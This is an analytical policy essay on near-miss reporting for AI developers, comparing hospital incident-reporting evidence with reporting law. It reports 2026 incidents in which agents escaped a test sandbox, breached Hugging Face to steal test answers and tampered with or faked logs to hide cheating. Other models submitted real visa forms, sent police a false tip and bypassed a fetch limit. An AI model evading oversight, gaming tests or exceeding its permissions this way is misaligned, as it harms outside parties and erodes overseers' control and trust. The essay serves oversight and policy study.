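# Near-miss reporting for large and small AI developers, and what hospital reporting systems show

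## Near misses, reporting systems and the kinds of AI developer

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because a late safeguard worked. Airlines, nuclear plants, chemical works and hospitals collect reports of near misses to correct faults before they injure anyone. Hospitals offer the most useful evidence because researchers have measured for decades what share of incidents hospital staff report. AI developers are at a much earlier stage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how regulators, companies and independent databases define, monitor and report AI incidents, and found no widely adopted system for detecting near misses.

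### Hazard, near miss and harm event

A hazard is an ongoing condition, while near misses and harm events happen at a particular moment. Suppose a hospital's ordering software lets doctors prescribe penicillin to patients with a recorded penicillin allergy without showing a warning. The missing warning is a hazard. It is a near miss if a doctor places such an order and a pharmacist stops it, and a harm event if the patient receives the drug and has a severe allergic reaction.

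Wald and Shojania, in *Incident Reporting*, a chapter of a 2001 US government review of patient safety, use "near miss" only for errors that somebody caught. When a patient with a penicillin allergy receives a related antibiotic and happens not to react, they call it a "no harm event". Barach and Small, in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000), use a broader definition, in which a near miss differs from a harmful event only in its outcome. The broader definition is better for deciding what people should report, since an error that was harmless only by luck is at least as alarming as one that somebody caught. But a good report form records whether the error was caught, because that indicates whether any safeguard worked.

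*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) provides the fullest set of definitions for AI. Under these definitions, a model's ability to produce a convincing fake video of a politician is a hazard. In their example of a near miss, a model makes a political deepfake for a user, but social media platforms take it down before it spreads. If the video had circulated and misled voters, it would have been a harm event. Wei and Heim also define a stage between hazard and near miss, called a "situation", in which the hazard meets an environment where it could do damage. A dangerous capability in a locked laboratory is only a hazard, but it becomes a situation when the model is released to the public.

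People find hazards by looking for them, through evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but a near miss can be found only after the model has acted on something outside itself. That can happen before release, since a model under test can harm the developer's own staff.

Near misses are harder to count for AI developers than for hospitals. When a pharmacist stops an order, one patient is involved, but a single fault in a model can recur across thousands of conversations in an afternoon. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count these repeats as one incident or many.

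### What a reporting system has to settle

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail, pesticides and healthcare, and reduced the design of a reporting system to seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from events, or accountability for them |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments |
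| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| Action after the report | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

A reporting system's policy goal constrains most of its other settings. The goal may be learning, which means finding out what went wrong and changing it, or accountability, which means making those responsible answer for it. One system could in theory do both, but Wei and Heim judge such systems rare, because the two goals favor conflicting choices for the other settings. Accountability requires a named reporter and a recipient with the power to fine. Learning depends on a candid account from whoever was closest to the mistake, and that person has good reason to keep quiet if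 the account may lead to a fine.

Near misses make this conflict worse. A regulator may hear about a death even if the staff involved don't report it, because there is a body, a family and a medical record. But the only witness to a near miss may be the person who made the error. Wei and Heim suggest building separate reporting systems for AI, each with one goal.

Mandatory reporting mostly covers severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. England's National Health Service (NHS) has used both in one system. According to *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England*, reporting of deaths from safety incidents became mandatory in June 2010, while reporting of incidents with no, low or moderate harm stayed voluntary. Over the next two years, reported deaths rose by 30% and incident reports of all kinds by 17%. The mandatory rule may have contributed to the rise in reported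 deaths, but it cannot account for the whole 30% because overall reporting was also rising.

The evidence that a mandate can change conduct is better in cybersecurity. Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%. But those laws concern harm that has already happened. Barach and Small argue that all reporting is voluntary to an extent. That seems right for near misses, because a duty to report has little force when nobody else knows there was anything to report.

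Of the twelve non-medical reporting systems that Barach and Small describe in detail, ten were confidential and two were anonymous. In a confidential system, the recipient knows who the reporter is and keeps it secret, so an analyst can call back and ask what the display showed or who else was in the room. An analyst cannot question an anonymous reporter, whose account may also be unreliable. Barach and Small still see a use for anonymity in a new system, until reporters have seen some results and begun to trust it.

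People report more readily to a body that cannot punish them, which is why NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the confidential reporting system for American aviation. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may prefer not to solicit reports that would reflect badly on its own work. But a body without regulatory powers can do little to hold anyone to account.

### The reporting equation

All these choices act on a chain of events inside an organisation, which a simple product describes:

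**reports = events × share noticed × share recognised as reportable × share then reported**

For a near miss to be reported, a person or monitoring software has to notice the event, and someone then has to recognize it as reportable and file a report. The last two steps are easy to confuse. *Fix and forget or fix and report*, an interview study of hospital staff, has an example of failure at each. One nurse describes picking up the wrong bag of intravenous fluid, seeing the mistake and putting the bag back. The nurse had been told that this was a near miss, but thought that staff "would drown in paperwork" if they reported every one. That event was recognized as a near miss but not reported. The study also records the view that an error someone had the chance to fix is not a near miss at all. People who hold this view don't recognize such errors as reportable, so a shorter form or a promise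 of immunity would not lead them to file reports.

Consider two invented organisations. Organisation A has 100 events in a year. Its staff notice 60% of them, recognise 80% of those as reportable and report 30% of what they recognise:

100 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 14.4

Organisation B has 40 events, and its shares are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7:

40 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 22.7

B is much safer than A, with fewer than half as many events, but it files more reports, about 23 to A's 14. A regulator who ranked the two by number of reports would send inspectors to B instead of A.

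A change in the number of reports over time is also weak evidence about safety. If A's staff became twice as willing to report, its total would double to about 29 with no change in safety. If A halved its events, its total would fall to about 7, but the same fall would occur if its staff became half as willing to report, and an outsider could not tell which had happened. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) therefore advises against judging English hospitals by their reporting rates.

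In hospitals, the product of the three shares can be very small. Wald and Shojania cite research on medical wards in which only 1.5% of adverse events, meaning events that caused harm, led to an incident report, so the product there was 0.015.

The equation leaves out duplicates and false alarms, which inflate the count, and it needs a fixed meaning for "reported". A company may capture an event, meaning record it in its own systems, without telling anyone outside. A regulator's count then also depends on the decision to report the event externally, which managers or lawyers may make long after an engineer has filed the internal report.

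### How common near misses are

English hospitals filed 5.88 million incident reports over about a decade. Howell and colleagues found that 70.3% of the incidents caused no harm and 0.9% caused severe harm or death, according to the person reporting. That is about 78 harmless incidents for each severe one, but only about 2.4 for each incident that caused any harm. The ratio of near misses to harm therefore depends on how severe the harm must be to count, even within a single dataset. These are ratios of reports, and the ratio of events could be very different if staff report harmful incidents more reliably than harmless ones.

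Mueller's *What is Near-Miss Reporting?* describes more than five million reports to an American Patient Safety Organization, which collects confidential reports from many hospitals. Two thirds concerned events that reached the patient, and only 15% were labelled near misses. Mueller also repeats the common belief that near misses are 10 to 100 times as frequent as actual events. If even the lower figure is right, an event that reached a patient was more than forty times as likely to be reported as a near miss was.

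The figure people quote most often is 300 near misses to one harm event. Wei and Heim give it as an upper estimate and cite the 2001 review that contains Wald and Shojania's chapter. Wald and Shojania put the range at 3 to 300 and cite, among others, Barach and Small, who give the same range with no calculation. Barach and Small cite three earlier works, including an essay on how organisations learn from very few cases and a study of a computerised sign-out program in a hospital. The top of the range is a hundred times the bottom, too wide for the range to be much of a measurement, and quoting only the top makes it look more precise than it is.

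The same number appeared earlier in industrial safety. H. W. Heinrich, an engineer at Travelers Insurance Company, wrote in a 1931 book that of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, compared the book's four editions and found little support for this ratio, which Heinrich had worded as an estimate. Heinrich described all 330 accidents as having the same cause in the first edition, as similar in the second, and as similar and involving the same person in the third. He explained none of these changes. He did not give the size of the underlying study, more than 5,000 cases, until the fourth edition, 28 years after the first. By his ratio, about 4,500 of those cases would have been accidents without injury, which firms in the 1920s rarely recorded. Nobody has found the research files, and the co-author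 of a later edition had only the earlier editions to work from.

Heinrich himself complained in *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, a paper from shortly before the book, that accident prevention "is handicapped by lack of statistics".

Even at face value, Heinrich's figures give 10 near misses to one harm event, not 300, because the 29 minor injuries are harm too. As Manuele points out, Heinrich counted as a "major injury" any case that went to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner, not just deaths and lost limbs. It is unclear whether the medical figure of 300 comes from Heinrich's, since none of the three works that Barach and Small cite for it is by him.

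Other published figures differ even more. *Understanding nurses' experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites an estimate of 7,700 near misses for each serious medical accident. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* (2008) tested whether the ratio is constant, using data on emergency attendances, medication errors and British road accidents, and found that the proportions of minor, moderate and severe outcomes shifted markedly. There is no reason to expect the ratio to be constant for AI.

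A more important dispute is whether near misses and disasters have the same causes. Barach and Small hold that they do, and that the outcome depends only on whether a recovery occurs. If so, people can learn about a disaster from every near miss without suffering the harm. Manuele replies that many serious injuries are singular events with few recorded precedents, and points to American workers' compensation claims, where the smallest claims fell about five times as much as those above $50,000. That comparison shows that severe harm does not fall in step with minor harm, but it leaves open whether near misses can teach us about severe harm. Manuele allows that frequent accidents can predict grave ones where a powerful source of energy is present. It is sensible to value a near miss by what it could have led to. One report of an agent that nearly wiped a hospital's records may be more useful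 than a thousand reports of a chatbot's rude replies.

### The kinds of AI developer

Which companies can notice and report such an event depends on their role as well as their size. California and New York laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. A large frontier developer typically trains its own models, serves them to the public and holds the logs, so it has a chance to notice a near miss at every stage.

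A small frontier developer has passed the same computing threshold as a large one but has less revenue. Its models may be as capable as the large developer's, but it may have fewer people to read the alerts.

Many more companies build on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, instead of training a frontier model themselves. They train the model further or build it into a product, such as an agent that acts inside customers' computer systems. A team of a dozen people can do this. The team sees what its product does in use, but when something goes wrong, it may be unable to tell whether the fault lies in its own work or in the original model.

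The publisher of the open weights, by contrast, knows how it trained the model but has no logs of what copies do on other people's machines. Its share noticed in the equation is therefore close to zero unless somebody reports a near miss to it. Publishers can be any size, and a large frontier developer that releases weights is in this position only for those models.

Outside evaluators test models that others have built. Wei and Heim classify them as third-party reporters, along with red-teamers and, in medicine, the doctors who treat a patient harmed by a product. Outside evaluators mostly find hazards, because they examine models under test conditions and seldom see them in use.

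A single near miss can involve several of these organisations. For example, when a small company's agent ignores an instruction to stop, that company may have the only log of it. An evaluator may have found months earlier that the model sometimes does this, and only the model's publisher can correct the weights for everyone else.

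## Which AI events should count as near misses

A rule that requires developers to report near misses has to specify which events it covers. Two incidents from 2026, both during internal tests at large frontier developers, show why that is hard.

### The Hugging Face breach and the visa forms

OpenAI uses a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can break into computer systems. It runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet, and switches off some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full ability. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased research prototype, got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. They obtained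 credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it on the company's own systems. The company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it but did not know which model the agent ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's technical report dates the end of the intrusion to 13 July and the announcement to 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day its staff compared evidence with Hugging Face and saw that both companies were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had therefore told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it.

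The technical report also describes earlier warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal software service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the service went down on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by another route. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of these signals.

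Anthropic's incident was much smaller. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model under test that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in all. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that 19 dated from August and one from May, that the department processed none, and that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic discovered the problem in late September, told the department on 8 October, and also briefed the White House. It is unclear whether a check at the department caught the forms, which would count as a safeguard that worked, or whether they stalled because they were incomplete.

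Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several such events and describes their real-world impact as "minimal". In one, a model used a police web form to send an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the police department flagged the tip as spam and did not pass it on for investigation. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms.

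The police tip and the visa forms are near misses. The Hugging Face breach is a harm event, because a company that had nothing to do with the test lost data and had to repair its systems. It was also a near miss for a worse harm, because agents with that much access could have damaged a service that many other developers rely on. A reporting rule therefore has to state which harms an event must have come close to causing.

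### What the definitions cover

Most official definitions of an AI incident start from harm that has already happened. Sidhu and colleagues compare several, including those of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation whose wording other bodies often borrow, and the EU's AI Act. They also include a 2025 proposal by Dixon and Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American think tank. This proposal builds on the OECD's wording but counts near misses as incidents.

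In October 2026, three US agencies took a different approach. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices, defines incidents by loss of control instead of harm. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.)

| Definition | What must have happened | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
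| OECD, "AI incident" | Harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Left out |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Left out |
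| California, "critical safety incident" | Any of four limbs, three of which require harm | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| New York, "critical safety incident" | The same as in California | The same as in California |
| CSET proposal, "AI incident" | Harm of the OECD's kinds, or a near miss | Included |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, "control incident" | An agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises its operator's controls | Defined separately, as a "control near-miss" |

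California's law, known as SB 53, has four limbs, and an event is reportable if it meets any one of them:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

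The parts of the definition covering stolen weights and loss of control apply only if someone is injured. The part on catastrophic risk requires more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the part on deception requires no harm. The theft of a frontier model's weights is therefore not reportable under the part on stolen weights unless someone has been hurt.

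New York's legislature first drafted a definition tied to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and then adopted California's. Illinois uses California's definition too, so how California interprets it matters in all three states.

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, and the financial loss was limited, so only the deception provision could still apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed that provision in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published the month of the breach. They thought the condition about tests was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived anyone, because it was unclear from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. They thought the hardest condition to meet was a materially higher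 catastrophic risk, because the breach was far from causing mass injury or destruction.

The evidence of deception has since become stronger. OpenAI's technical report states that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their logs so that the evaluator would not notice their cheating. An independent report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But the condition about catastrophic risk is as hard to apply as before.

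California's officials nevertheless treated the matter as clear. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That fairly describes the law's purpose, but it does not settle whether this incident met the deception limb. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarises the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits the deception limb, the only part of the law that could cover a near miss.

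Arnold and Llerena object that this kind of test is circular. A developer must know whether an event shows a higher catastrophic risk before it has to report it, yet governments want reports to find that out. The best evidence on the deception question came from investigations that OpenAI chose to carry out or allow, which supports their objection.

The federal definition of a control incident avoids this problem because it requires no harm and no estimate of catastrophe. Hoefer thinks the visa forms look much like a control incident, and that seems right. So an event that is only a near miss in terms of harm can be a full incident in terms of control. The agencies use "control near-miss" for an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but does not become one.

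The federal definition also has a gap, because it treats an action as "instructed" if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding commands in text that the agent reads. Suppose a fraudster's email tricks a company's agent into preparing a large payment, which an accountant then cancels. That is a near miss by any ordinary standard, but the definition would not treat the agent's action as a loss of control.

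### For and against a duty to report

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as events during training, evaluation and internal use. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the takeover of its internal service in early July, before the agents reached Hugging Face.

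The Frontier Model Forum published the opposing position two months before the breach. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) accepts that near misses can be relevant to safety but holds that voluntary channels generally suit them better. The Forum would reserve formal reports for events that meet precise thresholds. Its main reasons are that a broad duty would produce too many reports, that vague wording would make them inconsistent, and that companies would share less with one another if sharing could create a legal obligation.

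The worry about volume is reasonable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts of model activity for signs of internet access. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and a Claude model then reviewed those. The review found the four incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems that Anthropic already knew about, and no others as severe. Anthropic alone would have had to file 9.2 million reports if the law required one for every flagged transcript, but only four if it required one for every confirmed break-in.

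So the number of reports depends mostly on the stage at which the duty applies, and a legislature can choose a late stage. The number also depends on how severe an event must be. Within weeks of publishing that search, Anthropic found the visa forms and the police tip, which it regards as much less severe than the break-ins. A duty that covered them would produce more than four reports, but far fewer than 9.2 million. Reaching the late stage also costs money, because a model may have to read millions of transcripts. A large developer can do that, but a team of a dozen may not be able to.

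The evidence supports GovAI's position on rare signals. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, dating from January. The company had had that incident in its records for months, and found it because another company's report had prompted a search. No company is likely to see many such events, so a developer that doesn't share one may be withholding a large part of the available evidence.

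All this happened without a legal duty, as supporters of voluntary channels can point out, but it began when a victim noticed the attack and went public. No victim came forward about the warnings in May and June, and the public learned of them only after the breach. Mission Local also describes a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

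A company that discloses voluntarily also decides how much outsiders may examine. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour, but limited them to 18 days of activity. The researchers agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. As Arnold and Llerena point out, a company that discloses voluntarily attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent, which gives companies a reason not to disclose.

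The Forum's own channel is narrower than one would expect from its argument. Since March 2025, its members have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A report of what an agent did in a particular case is covered only if it reveals one of these. The Forum plans to admit other frontier companies, but the scheme makes no provision for small developers that build agents on open-weight models.

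A duty to report might not have brought out the warnings at OpenAI either. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages in early July. A specific rule might have helped, because an engineer who knows that any unauthorised route to the internet is reportable can report one without working out what it means. This is speculation about one case, but it suggests that the wording of a duty can affect what staff recognise as well as what they report.

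The Forum is right that vague wording does harm, but in AI law it has so far led to silence rather than a flood of reports. Arnold and Llerena were unsure about California's deception provision, officials read it as excluding the breach, and the Assembly's summary omitted it. The chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. A company that decides for itself whether an ambiguous duty applies has a strong incentive to decide that it does not.

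The White House's wording is vaguer still. Curi and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, responded to Anthropic's disclosures by demanding that companies immediately disclose "incidents involving their models", a process it called "not optional". The statement does not define an incident. Read literally, it covers a chatbot's wrong answer about train times. A cautious company and a relaxed one could report very different events and both claim to comply.

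The objections about volume and vagueness are reasons to draft a duty carefully rather than to have none. The Forum's point about sharing is harder to answer, because a company may well tell its competitors less if each admission could create an obligation to a regulator. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours for companies that report early, and whether a duty makes companies less candid will depend partly on how well these protect them.

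The Forum also groups near misses with "lower-severity incidents", which confuses the harm an event caused with the harm it could have caused. The takeover of OpenAI's internal service harmed nobody outside the company, yet it was a warning of the most serious incident OpenAI disclosed that summer. The industry is also divided on this question. OpenAI, a Forum member, has asked for a stronger version of SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

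### Three ways to write a trigger

The trigger is the condition that makes an event reportable. A drafter could list the events that count, or set a level of harm that an event might have caused, or count the safeguards that failed. For comparison, take three invented rules:

- **List of events:** report if an agent, without authorisation, gains access to a system, sends something to an outside party, or gets round a limit on its access.
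- **Potential severity:** report if the event could plausibly have killed someone or caused $10 million in damage.
- **Failed safeguards:** report if at least two safeguards failed.

The table applies them to six events, five of which come from the incidents above. The other comes from Anthropic's account of its own break-ins. A test environment that should have been offline was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. The table covers this event as it stood before any model had used the connection.

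| Event | List of events | Potential severity | Failed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Report | Report | Report |
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal service | Report | Unclear | Report |
| Anthropic's model files 20 visa applications | Report | No report | Unclear |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | Report | Unclear | No report |
| A test environment is left online by mistake | No report | Report | No report |
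| Anthropic's model uses link shorteners to get round a limit on fetching web pages | Report | No report | No report |

The three rules give the same result only for the Hugging Face breach, the one event in the table that obviously harmed an outsider. Whether a near miss is reportable depends almost entirely on which trigger is chosen.

A list is the easiest rule to apply. An on-call engineer can tell whether an agent sent a form to an outside website without guessing what might have followed. But this list puts the use of a link shortener on the same level as a break-in, and it leaves out the exposed test environment because no agent had yet done anything. A list can also include only what its drafters foresaw, and few people drafting one in 2025 would have thought of agents leaving notes for each other on a software service. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to revise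 the scope of reporting as unforeseen events occur. The drafters must also decide whether 20 visa forms count as 20 reports or one. One report per underlying fault, with the number of repeats, would limit the volume of reports without hiding how often the fault occurred.

Potential severity is closest to what people care about, and it is the only one of the three rules that covers the exposed test environment. But somebody has to judge what might have happened, often with few facts and a stake in the answer. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders had evidence of a compromised internal service. Whether that could have led to $10 million in damage was debatable then, and it seems more plausible now that agents have broken into another company. The false police tip is also hard to classify. It named no suspect, but officers who believed it might have questioned an innocent person, and estimates of how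 badly that could have ended will vary. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to agree on severity scores in advance, which would at least stop them from choosing a convenient scale after the event. The agencies still list a common scale as future work.

Counting failed safeguards gives a measure of how close an event came to harm. Suppose a system has three independent safeguards, each of which misses one dangerous action in ten, and agents attempt 10,000 dangerous actions:

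10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 get past one safeguard

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100 get past two

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 get past all three and cause harm

A regulator that required a report after two failures would receive 100 reports, 90 of them about near misses. If it required a report after a single failure, it would receive 1,000. The regulator can therefore adjust the number of reports by changing how many failures trigger one, without asking anyone to imagine a disaster.

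The arithmetic depends on the safeguards being independent, and agents can undermine that. At OpenAI, many tests relied on one shared software service, so agents that controlled it could get around several barriers at once. OpenAI concluded from the breach that security controls must be independent of one another.

The count also depends on what a company chooses to call a safeguard. In the visa case, two safeguards failed if the practice form and monitoring both count, but a company could argue that a practice form is only test equipment. In the police case, Anthropic had given the model no instruction about forms, so monitoring was the only safeguard that failed. Counting failures this way favors companies with fewer safeguards. A small developer with only one can never have two fail, so the rule would cover none of its near misses.

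Counting the remaining safeguards would be better. If developers had to report any event with no more than one safeguard left between it and harm, the police tip would be reportable, because only the spam filter remained. A developer with a single safeguard would have to report every dangerous action that safeguard stopped. This could mean many reports, but it would also give the developer a good reason to add another safeguard.

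The three approaches work best together. A short list of events can define what developers must report, since staff can apply it quickly and a regulator can check whether they did. A severity test can then add dangerous events missing from the list, such as the exposed test environment, and determine which reports are urgent. Developers should record the number of remaining safeguards on the report form, where an analyst can question it. For minor events on the list, Arnold and Llerena's suggestion that companies be allowed to combine reports would be enough. A developer could give a regulator one quarterly figure for incidents involving link shorteners, and a separate account of the incident in which its agents took over a server.

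## How near misses are noticed, and how many are missed

Even a well-drafted trigger does nothing about an event that nobody notices. An organisation can't use its own records to count the events it misses, because they contain only what it noticed. Somebody has to search for events by another method and then check which ones the organisation had captured. US government inspectors have done this twice for hospitals, but nobody appears to have published a comparable check of an AI developer.

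### What inspectors found in hospitals

In 2022 the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. Its reviewers examined the medical records of 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018, all on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. They found 299 harm events. In 2023 HHS OIG inspectors asked the hospitals concerned whether their incident reporting or other surveillance systems had picked up each event, and 154 hospitals gave answers covering 266 of the events.

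HHS OIG published the results in July 2025 in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Hospitals failed to capture 49% of the events, and inspectors could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals had definitely captured the remaining 94 events, about 35%. They therefore missed between 49% and 65% of events, and the "half" in the title is the low end of that range.

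For 46% of the missed events, staff did not think the patient had been harmed. For another 18%, the hospital did not usually record that kind of event. HHS OIG found that hospitals often gave these answers because they defined harm narrowly. Many of these events were lost at the recognition step of the reporting equation. A nurse may have seen the infection or the bleeding and taken it for an ordinary complication. Staff had some grounds for this view, since the reviewers judged that better care could have prevented only 43% of the harm.

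Hospitals were no more likely to capture serious harm than temporary harm. They missed harm from surgery and other procedures more often than other kinds. Teaching hospitals missed more than other hospitals. The inspectors thought this might be because teaching hospitals give more complex care.

Capturing an event seldom led to a change. The inspectors had enough information to follow up on 48 of the captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these, and 11 of the investigations led to an improvement such as staff training or closer monitoring.

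A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), examined whether hospitals reported the same 94 events externally. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, and hospitals reported five. They made four of the nine reports required by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, and one of the eight required by states. (Two events had to be reported to both.) The events that hospitals did not report to states included two deaths and two cases of permanent harm.

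Confusion about the rules probably explains part of this. One hospital did not report an intestinal infection because its staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. In other cases staff did not know whether anyone had filed a report, and the inspectors counted these events as not reported. The figure of five out of 15 also comes from a very small sample. Hospitals voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 events to outside bodies, not counting reports to Patient Safety Organizations, which federal law keeps confidential.

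So the outside reporting rate for required events was about a third, and that is a third of what hospitals had already captured. If they had captured reportable events at the same 35% rate as the rest, the two steps together would give:

0.35 × 0.33 = 0.12

A regulator would then have heard of roughly one in eight of the patient injuries that hospitals were already required to report.

### Whether hospitals have improved since 2012

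The inspectors' earlier study, from 2012, found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events. The fall from 86% to 49% is large, and HHS OIG says that it "suggests improvement". Both studies, whose samples were ten years apart, began with an independent review of records from a national sample of Medicare patients and then traced the harm events back to the hospitals.

But the two studies seem to have counted different things as capture. AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a summary by the US agency for healthcare research, describes the earlier result in terms of incident reports that staff never filed. The later study also counted events found by other surveillance systems. Hospitals had most often found the 94 captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time patient monitoring (40%). A hospital whose staff filed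 no more reports than before could therefore have done much better in the second study than in the first.

The 16% of unclear events can't explain the fall, because even if hospitals had missed all of them, the total missed would be 65%. The delay before the survey probably made the fall look smaller, since hospitals were answering in 2023 about events from 2018, and some may have lost track of what they had captured. Hospitals probably know about a larger share of their harm events than they used to, but the figures don't show how much larger, or whether staff have become more willing to report.

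Hospitals' reporting to states has not clearly improved. In the earlier sample, hospitals reported three of the 35 events that state rules covered. In the later sample, they reported one of eight, all of which they had captured.

The inspectors recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions of harm and that surveyors hold hospitals to their duty to learn from it. HHS OIG's tracker lists four recommendations, none of them implemented. HHS OIG closed the one about surveyors in November 2025, although CMS had not acted on it.

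### Why hospitals probably miss more near misses

These studies cover only harm events. Near misses are usually expected to be captured less often than harm events because they are less serious and people pay less attention to them. The 2025 study gives that argument little support, since severity made no difference to whether harm events were captured.

The most common explanation for a missed event was that staff did not think it was harm. A near miss by definition causes no harm, so this explanation applies to all of them. The two methods that found most of the captured events also rely on signs of injury in the patient. If a nurse hangs the wrong bag of fluid and then takes it down, the patient's temperature and blood tests stay normal and there may be nothing in the notes. The inspectors' own record review would also have missed it.

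Software can log some near misses, such as when a pharmacist rejects an order or a barcode scanner blocks a drug. Records may capture quite a large share of the errors that a machine stops, but very few of those that a person quietly corrects. This difference matters for AI developers because their systems already run on software that can record each step.

### How an AI developer notices a near miss

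Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database table by mistake, restores it from a backup and tells the customer that the task is done. If the log contains only the conversation, the job looks successful. A reviewer needs the list of commands to find the near miss. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving the agent's actions and any changes to its task or permissions. They also want developers to record the organisation around the agent, including which safeguards were in place and who approved what. The developer should store all this where the agent cannot alter it.

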